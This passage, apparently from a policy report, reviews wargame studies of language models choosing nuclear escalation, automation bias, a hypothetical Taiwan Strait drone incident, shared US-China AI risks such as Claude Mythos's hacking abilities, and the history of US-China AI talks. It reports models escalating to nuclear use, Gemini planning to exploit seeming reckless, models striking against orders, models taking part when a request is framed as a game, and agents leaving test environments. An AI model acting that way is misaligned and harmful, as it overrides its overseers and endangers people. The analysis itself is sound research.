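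Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the line for nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, some about national survival, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

The games also included accidents. Any nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the player had chosen, and the opponent never learned that the escalation was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of limited strikes in the other. Some models saw an advantage in their own accidents. After one, Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was reckless.

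*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions rather than games against an opponent. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common, reaching 22 per cent of answers for the Chinese model GLM-4.7.

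The models were also inconsistent. The team asked every question five times, and in the escalation scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. Models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference does not necessarily show bias, since governments have different nuclear policies, and some answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

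Part of the gap between Payne's 95 per cent and this 2 per cent comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. Reaching 95 per cent would take a chance of about 9 per cent per decision, so Payne's players were still several times more likely to use nuclear weapons at each decision.

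### From games to real crises

The rules of Payne's game probably account for much of that readiness, since a model may escalate simply because doing so helps it win. The side that takes the more forceful action gains ground, and a large enough gain wins the game. Threats against cities count in full only after someone has used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the players read that whoever strikes first "will likely survive and dominate".

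Payne responds that the three models behaved very differently under the same rules. Two copies of GPT-5.2 once played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The rules therefore do not force models to escalate, although they do penalize restraint. Real governments also give their advisers goals, deadlines and hostile descriptions of the enemy, so a model that reacts strongly to such wording could cause trouble outside a game.

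Presenting a decision as a game can change how a model responds. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to say directly whether a country should launch a nuclear attack, but all nine models in the study took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Tests in English may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model would tell a Chinese staff officer.

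Models can sound much calmer when they have nothing to win. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reports how several models assessed the real war with Iran as it unfolded. The models did not assume the worst, and came to describe the conflict as a regional war with worldwide economic effects. Their task was closer to an intelligence analyst's job, which does not include choosing whether to escalate.

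Human players escalate too. In the wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, expert teams that began with a de-escalatory move still chose aggressive actions in the second round 65 per cent of the time. GPT-4 did so 73 per cent of the time, a difference within the margin of error, and GPT-4o did so 86 per cent of the time. Rivera and colleagues point to other wargames in which people were more cautious than the models they tested. But no people played Payne's game or answered the CSIS questions, so neither study can show that today's models are more likely to escalate than officials. Even a model that is no worse than a person could be dangerous, because hundreds of officers might consult it and make the same mistake at once.

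Models change every few months, and not always for the better. GPT-4 escalated less than GPT-3.5, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a later test of 12 newer models in which some launched nuclear strikes against orders. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, though Claude Opus 4.7's escalation score rose by only 0.015. The leading models of December 2026 are newer than any of these. An army would need to test the exact model it planned to use, with the instructions and documents its staff would give it.

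Perhaps the most important objection is that no state is known to let a language model decide whether to use force in a crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No humans made decisions in the games by Rivera and Payne, so the results are weak evidence of how often a government would escalate. They are more useful as warnings that models could give bad advice, though the harm would depend on whether people followed it.

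### When people trust the software too much

Automation bias has already contributed to deaths. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries killed three people in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to failures in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and partly to crews' habit of relying on its automatic settings.

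People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting correct advice from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

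Horowitz and Kahn studied both tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI switched after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among those who knew a little more and 16 per cent among the most knowledgeable. A little knowledge seems to make people more trusting, though the differences are modest and some people switched to the right answer.

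Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those rates include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

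The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Judging by the totals, this figure appears to include trials in which people had agreed with the advice from the start, so it probably overstates how much the groups distrusted the advice.

Cadets switched more often when the human or AI adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). By contrast, the AI weapon's accuracy made no measurable difference to the experts in the Taiwan Strait wargame, although 48 teams may be too few to detect a small effect.

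Training may explain why the cadets did better, but they also took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were students earning a little course credit, with no lives at stake. Participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. An officer who sees the software's answer first has no independent judgement to compare it with and could be easier to mislead.

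### An uncrewed vessel in the Taiwan Strait

If China began inspecting ships bound for Taiwan, an American destroyer might send an armed uncrewed vessel ahead at night to watch the area. That vessel could make mistakes, and a Chinese vessel in the same role could make the same ones.

At 2:10 a.m. the vessel's software mistakes a Chinese fisheries patrol ship for a missile boat about to fire, because a crane on its deck resembles a launcher. A different type of sensor might catch the error. The engineers could also have designed the software to label a ship "unknown" when it looks unlike anything in the training data.

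An operator on the destroyer has one minute to decide whether to approve a shot. Too much trust in the software matters most here, and the navy could reduce it by requiring operators to identify the other ship themselves before they see the software's answer. The navy could also forbid the uncrewed vessel to fire in its own defence. Since nobody is on board, the navy could let it retreat, or even be sunk, while someone identifies the other ship.

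The operator approves the shot, and six Chinese sailors die. Washington considers it an accident, but Chinese commanders see an attack. The United States could quickly admit the error and share the vessel's video and records, over a hotline if the two sides have a working one. Beijing might still suspect a cover story, but the evidence would give Chinese leaders a reason to wait.

Before anyone can explain, Chinese coastal radars automatically begin tracking the destroyer. The destroyer's software treats this as preparation for a missile launch and starts jamming the radars, and Chinese drones respond by moving closer. Either navy could stop the escalation by limiting what its software may do without an officer's approval. It might let the software shoot down an incoming missile but not jam radars on land.

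The jamming also blinds a radar that warns China's nuclear forces of an attack. No American intended that, so this is inadvertent escalation. Planners could have prevented it by putting the radar's frequencies off limits, but only if they had known what the radar was for.

By 3 a.m., staff in both capitals are asking decision-support software for options. The Chinese staff describe an unprovoked attack, the American staff describe missiles that may launch before dawn, and both systems recommend striking first. The staff could rephrase the question several times, include withdrawal among the options, and tell their leaders if the answers differ. The president could also order the destroyer to pull back, which would give both governments more time.

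Leaders sometimes stop at this point. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said a general had told him about 150 people would die, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Restraint can be easier when only an uncrewed system is lost, but Xi would be under much more pressure to respond after the deaths of six sailors.

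The crisis could have ended at any of six points: the identification, the operator's decision, the explanation, the automatic exchange, the jamming of the radar, and the advice to leaders. If the safeguard at each point failed independently one time in five, all six would fail in about one such encounter in 15,600. If each failed half the time, all six would fail in one encounter in 64. A tense week could weaken all six at once, because operators would expect an attack, leaders would doubt explanations, and commanders would give their software more freedom to respond.

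## Shared dangers and the case for talking to a rival

A *shared danger* from AI harms both the United States and China, whoever built the system. If someone used an AI model to design a contagious virus, for example, the virus would infect people in both countries. Other dangers are posed by one state to the other, such as an AI-guided Chinese missile, which threatens the United States but helps protect China. In a crisis over Taiwan, Washington and Beijing would mainly fear this second kind of danger.

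The United States and China have some similar problems that each government can deal with alone. One is the protection of children, which Xiao (2026) suggests as an easy subject for talks in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. A chatbot that harms a child in Ohio does no damage in Sichuan. Officials could still learn from each other, though they could learn as much from a friendly country.

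Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University names three shared risks in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026): AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks, and loss of control over AI agents. He distinguishes them from the competition over chips and models. Cyberattacks are the hardest of the three to classify, and they did the most to bring the two governments back to talks.

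### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public because it was too good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

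An attacker also needs an *exploit*, which is code that uses a flaw to break in. Mythos could write those too, said Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In one case it combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's best public model at the time had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

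Anthropic profits when people think its models are powerful, but the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large improvement. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the biggest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing in 2023.

Anthropic first gave Mythos to eleven outside partners and more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the group later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

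In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later, the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable. Officials soon lifted the restriction on Fable but continued to limit Mythos 5 to approved American users. Since October, qualified security professionals have been able to apply for access to Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos 5.1.

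Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, and Carl Schonander, a former American diplomat, call the April announcement the turning point for restarting talks with China. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the aim was to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Skilled government hackers could already break into many networks, and Mythos showed that criminal gangs might soon be able to do the same. Washington could order an American company to hold back a model, but it had no such power over a Chinese one.

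The timing supports their view, though Mythos was probably not the only cause. Trump and Xi had already discussed AI when they met in Busan in October 2025, as Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) recounts.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October 2026 that open-weight models are about six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. The best of them, GLM-5.3, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July AISI found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so their results do not show that the gap is growing again.

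AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks that each required a single skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as an American model released four months earlier. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The network had no defenders watching for intruders, so real attacks on well-guarded targets would be harder.

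If Epoch AI's gap between closed and open-weight models applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between early October and early November 2026. It could take longer because Mythos was a large jump. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict how soon open-weight developers will repeat that jump. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the best closed American models.

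GLM-5.3 may be closer to the leading models at hacking. It scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On a harder test of writing exploits, it ranked third among the models Z.ai tried, behind those two. Fable's safeguards block some questions about hacking, which may have lowered its scores.

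A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and ban users. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and users can remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. GLM-5.2 had little of this training to remove, since it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the safety group SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

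Even a few extra months matter to defenders. Suppose they use a closed model to find a set of flaws, then fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. After four months 41 per cent are left, and after seven months 21 per cent, so three more months roughly halve the number of flaws that an attacker with an open-weight model can exploit.

Repairs can also help attackers. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive the update, and the fix shows where the flaw is. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

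China and the United States share part of this danger because their companies use much of the same software and their economies depend on each other. In an earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander cite a warning that a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing could affect the world as the COVID pandemic did.

But Chinese officials also see Mythos as a danger from the United States. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Mythos and an OpenAI model could put the country's critical infrastructure at serious risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Criminals and a rival government might use the same model to attack a power grid, but only the criminal attack is a danger both countries share.

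### Biological misuse and loss of control

Biological misuse fits the definition of a shared danger better than cyberattack does, because neither government could keep a contagious disease inside the other's borders. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) describes the fear that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

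There is less public evidence about whether AI could help someone carry out a biological attack than about whether it could help with hacking. Researchers can let a model attack a simulated network, but they cannot safely test whether it would help someone start an epidemic. An attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill. Neither government can assume that the other would never want biological weapons, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining the 1972 treaty that banned them.

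*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. An AI that copied itself onto computers around the world would threaten both countries, whichever one it came from. People disagree about how likely this is. In 2026 AI agents left their test environments more than once, but those incidents fell far short of an AI that nobody can shut down.

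Chinese regulators have taken the risk of losing control of AI seriously since at least 2024. In an official safety framework that September, they said they could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources by itself, copied itself and sought power. A year later they added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence. Xi told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. Some Chinese scientists go further. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

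Even so, the Chinese government distrusts American warnings about AI. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, it has dismissed some as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, accepts that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but does not want it to become a cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

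As the two-state race model shows, two governments can agree that losing control of AI would be a disaster for both and still race towards it.

### The argument for talks

The case for talking to a rival about AI has four premises:

1. Some dangers of AI are shared.
2. Neither state can manage them alone.
3. Talking changes what the two states do.
4. The gains exceed the costs.

Members of Congress do not divide neatly by party on talks with China. When Semafor asked three senators in May, the Republican James Lankford supported talks, and the Democrat Andy Kim, a former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner.

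State-backed hacking is the main reason to doubt that the first premise holds for cyberattacks. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) expects China to keep hacking American infrastructure whatever the presidents agree. A government that collects secret software flaws to use in attacks has little reason to help a rival fix them.

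AI may weaken that reason, because it makes secrets harder to keep. Suppose a secret flaw is worth 1 to a government if nobody else finds it within a year, but the government loses 3 if criminals find it first and use it against the country's own hospitals and power companies. Secrecy is worth 0.95 − 0.15, or 0.8, if the chance of that is 5 per cent, and 0.5 − 1.5, or −1, if it is 50 per cent. Once the chance passes 25 per cent, the government does better to have the flaw repaired. As models that find flaws by the thousand spread, the chance rises for everybody, and cyberattack becomes more of a shared danger. But governments can also break in with stolen passwords or through old, unrepaired flaws, and they have no reason in this calculation to stop doing so.

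One objection to the second premise is that the United States could protect itself by repairing its own systems, keeping its best models closed and slowing China down with chip controls. Anthropic argues that cyber risk is a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead".

A lead does not stop the spread, though, because the safeguards on a closed American model are no use against an attacker who can download an equally capable Chinese one. American caution therefore delays the danger only for roughly as long as the Chinese model takes to catch up. Chinese caution is just as limited, because the United States does not restrict open-weight models either, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encourages them. There would be little chance of managing the danger without both countries, and even together they might not be able to if developers elsewhere reached the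 same level.

The third premise is the weakest. In the race model with *r* = 60, a state does better if its rival is careful, even if the state itself plans to race, so it will promise to be careful either way. The rival therefore learns nothing from the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument about stag hunt games in 1990.

MacCarthy and Schonander avoid the problem by proposing only that technical experts from the two governments exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with no bargaining or promises. Each side would then act for its own reasons, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel". If American experts described a good way to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, Chinese engineers could try it on their own models and see whether it worked, without having to trust the Americans. This is a good answer for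 methods, but a government that finds a danger in its own model may still release it.

The historical evidence is mixed. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to help its own firms. The security company FireEye saw far fewer Chinese intrusions by 2016, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

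MacCarthy and Schonander's examples do not settle the matter. They mention Cold War cooperation on satellite monitoring and inspections, but that cooperation served treaties with binding limits, which they do not want for AI. They also cite the 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons, but acknowledge that neither side's policy depended on the other's. The diplomats negotiated the timing and form of the announcement. The statement shows that rivals can declare the same policy, but not that talking changed either side's policy.

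Talks can also help the US learn about China's plans, even if they don't change China's behaviour. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, says in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talking is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going". She adds that a country that stays away cannot understand the other's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to send people who know very little.

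### Leaks, chips and empty meetings

Talks cost almost no money, so the fourth premise depends on what else a government might give away. Blumenthal worries about the theft of intellectual property, a concern widely shared in Washington. Xiao notes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that the State Department told its diplomats in April to warn foreign governments about the distillation of American models. But distillation does not depend on meetings between officials, so cancelling them would not prevent it.

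Sharing safety methods risks a more serious leak. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers have to get it to hack as well as it can, and explaining how they did this also gives the other side some help with hacking. The two governments could discuss how to design a test and what result should stop a release, while keeping the test questions secret. That would reduce the risk but also make the exchange less useful.

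Other sceptics fear that Beijing will use the talks to win concessions on chips. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, urges the Trump administration to reject any agreement that weakens export controls, and doubts that guardrails will constrain China if nobody can verify or enforce them. The fear has some basis. The Fudan paper expected the AI talks to lean towards trade and export controls, because trade negotiators were coordinating them. Xiao suggests that governments avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue, which would be a small concession.

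Supporters of talks mostly agree that chips should stay off the agenda. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter chip controls, thinks even those would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". So far he seems to be right, since Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen after the November rule on rented chips.

McGuire also wants agreements that would somewhat constrain China's AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose this, since Chinese officials would take it as proof that safety talks are another form of chip control. They would also keep Chinese access to American models out of the talks, which makes the talks easier to hold but removes the help that Chinese defenders might want most.

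The last worry is that the talks will achieve nothing. According to the Fudan paper, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, thinks past technology talks with China involved much process and little substance. Supporters can reply that even a tiny benefit would justify the cost of holding talks. If talks cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, they would save $100 million a year on average. But that benefit would disappear if the talks also created a one in 10,000 chance each year of giving away something worth a trillion dollars, and nobody can measure chances that small.

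Harding suggests a more practical standard: judging meetings by what China does afterwards. He warns that "stability" would serve Beijing if it held back American responses while Chinese pressure continued. An empty dialogue could do harm in this way if officials stopped objecting to cyberattacks in order to keep the meetings going. The argument for talks is therefore strongest for a narrow exchange that either government could do without.

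### What Chinese scholars and officials want

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua, also favours a narrow exchange. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that talk of a race hides how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other, rewards speed over safety, and makes even defensive steps look hostile. The second point is consistent with the race models. But the incentives would remain even if people stopped calling it a race, and Xi has also spoken of winning.

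Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposes exchanges on safety testing, shared definitions of risks, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. She would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists. The two governments could name kinds of infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. This comes closer to dealing with state-backed hacking than MacCarthy and Schonander's plan does, but it also relies on promises that are hard to check. She criticises Washington for adding restrictions while it asks for cooperation, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own.

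In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) sets three conditions for cooperation, the first of which is reciprocity. The two countries can compare testing methods and safety reports, but China will not accept American test results as an international standard or allow intrusive audits of model weights and training data. In Cai's view, CAISI is free to test Chinese models, but its findings do not bind China.

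Her second condition is that the talks have boundaries. They can cover serious risks such as attacks on infrastructure and AI in nuclear command, but security should not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. These boundaries will be hard to keep in practice, because open-weight models are the most likely way for criminals to get advanced hacking tools. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a compromise in which the two sides discuss how to make such models safer, without the US pressing China to stop releasing them. Nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that users cannot remove, so this would be more a research project than a solution.

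The third condition is openness, which means that developing countries must have a say. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing think tank, puts more weight on the two big powers. In a May essay summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, it argues that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules. It cites Mythos as an example of fast-growing risk and warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

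青原 (2026) published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") in November in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. It also reports that criminals used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities in 2026, though it does not name the cities. It concludes that no country can handle such risks alone.

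*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. The language may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, but it goes only a little further than what Chinese regulators have written since 2024. The essay does not call for slowing AI down. It blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls that have damaged trust and made cooperation on military AI harder.

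The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and moving on to harder ones as trust grows. This order is the most awkward part of the essay for supporters of talks, because the threat to human survival would presumably come late. The essay also recommends that countries share tools for detecting risks and tracing software flaws, which is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander propose. Those tools are more urgent than the rest of its list, since joint work on flood warnings could take years to build trust and open-weight models are only about half a year behind in hacking.

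## Official US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

In three years, American and Chinese officials have held two publicly reported sessions on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. The rest of the official record comes from meetings between the two presidents, which lasted from an hour to an afternoon and also covered Taiwan, tariffs and ongoing wars. After each meeting, the two governments publish separate accounts, known as readouts. A readout shows what a government wants people to know, which may differ from what took up most of the meeting.

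### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) states that they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced the talks in two sentences without stating their purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement modest and noted that its form and content were still unclear.

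At Woodside, the two sides also resumed high-level military communication, two regular series of defence talks, and telephone calls between theatre commanders, who would run a war in the region. China had cut several of these contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The White House listed the military contacts in a different paragraph from AI, and the two governments have mostly discussed the two subjects separately since.

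The AI talks opened in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

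Before the talks, an American official said the two sides would exchange views on technical risks but would not issue a joint statement, according to Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*. The two sides planned to compare what each meant by "risk" and "safety" and to describe their own rules.

Afterwards both governments praised the tone of the talks but reported different complaints. In the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Watson said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". She did not explain what kind of misuse, as Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. The Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, does not mention those concerns. It records a "stern stance" against American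 restrictions on Chinese AI, which the White House statement omits. China also wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules, while the Americans spoke only of building "global consensus".

### Why Geneva stalled

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports, citing four people who attended the talks, that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The attendees said the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic question and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in the article that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The article quotes no Chinese participant, so this is mainly the American account.

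MacCarthy and Schonander write that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The delegation lists support only part of this. A diplomat responsible for relations with America did lead the Chinese team, but at least three of the bodies represented on his team deal with technology. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe the meeting as focused on military AI, but neither government mentioned military AI in its readout.

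The American team was not especially technical either, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). It says generalist diplomats and security staff ran the Geneva channel without the institutions that can test advanced models or have authority over them. Both descriptions could be partly right, since Chhabra and Center specialized in technology policy but did not run a testing laboratory.

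The two governments' different aims probably mattered more than the different makeup of their delegations. A Chinese delegation full of engineers would still have had to protest about chips if Beijing had told it to. Washington wanted a specialised channel on safety and misuse. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares Beijing's approach to its earlier climate diplomacy, which also used a technical subject to steady the whole relationship.

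Sullivan adds that Xi and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, accepted the need for cooperation in principle but felt much less urgency than the Americans. That may have changed quickly, since Chinese regulators published their warning about power-seeking AI only four months after the Geneva talks.

### Two years without a session

Sullivan met Wang in Beijing in August 2024, and they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to China Daily (2024). They also arranged a video call between theatre commanders. Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* says the promise of a second round came from Beijing. The second round did not take place while Biden was president.

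Biden and Xi reached one understanding before Biden left office, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The White House presented this as building on the AI dialogue and on each country's support for the other's AI resolution at the UN. How much the Geneva talks contributed is unclear, because neither readout from Geneva mentions nuclear weapons.

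Sullivan called Lima "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found them "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested. The Geneva channel and the State Department post that Center had held both lapsed with the change of administration. American officials still talked to China about AI, but mostly about chips and computing power.

Some Chinese experts wanted the talks to resume. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a new official dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In May, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said there was "almost no support" in Washington for formal discussions with China on AI governance, and that policymakers saw a winner-takes-all race. He was speaking weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, just as the White House was changing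 its mind.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On the Sunday before, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel to communicate about AI, but that its form was "yet to be determined". China's foreign ministry would not confirm any plan, but Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

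On 19 May, after the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths, and a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment.

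Trump and Bessent confirmed the talks only in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, then doubted that rivals could agree on any, saying, "It does not really work that way too much." A moment later he said, "we want to have some guardrails." Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices.

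The Asia Society takes the lack of a written US statement as an early sign that US institutions were less ready. Domestic politics may also explain it. Bessent had privately recommended government reviews of new models, and technology companies had objected so strongly that the White House sent them a memo promising reviews would be voluntary. A fact sheet about guardrails agreed with China could have restarted that dispute.

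Beijing had its own reason to want the talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or an excuse to restrict China's access. Lee thinks they then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep China from using them, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. A government with that worry might want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis, whatever it thought of superintelligence.

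Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen. Xiao recounts that in the meantime, American officials accused Chinese developers of copying American models, and Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

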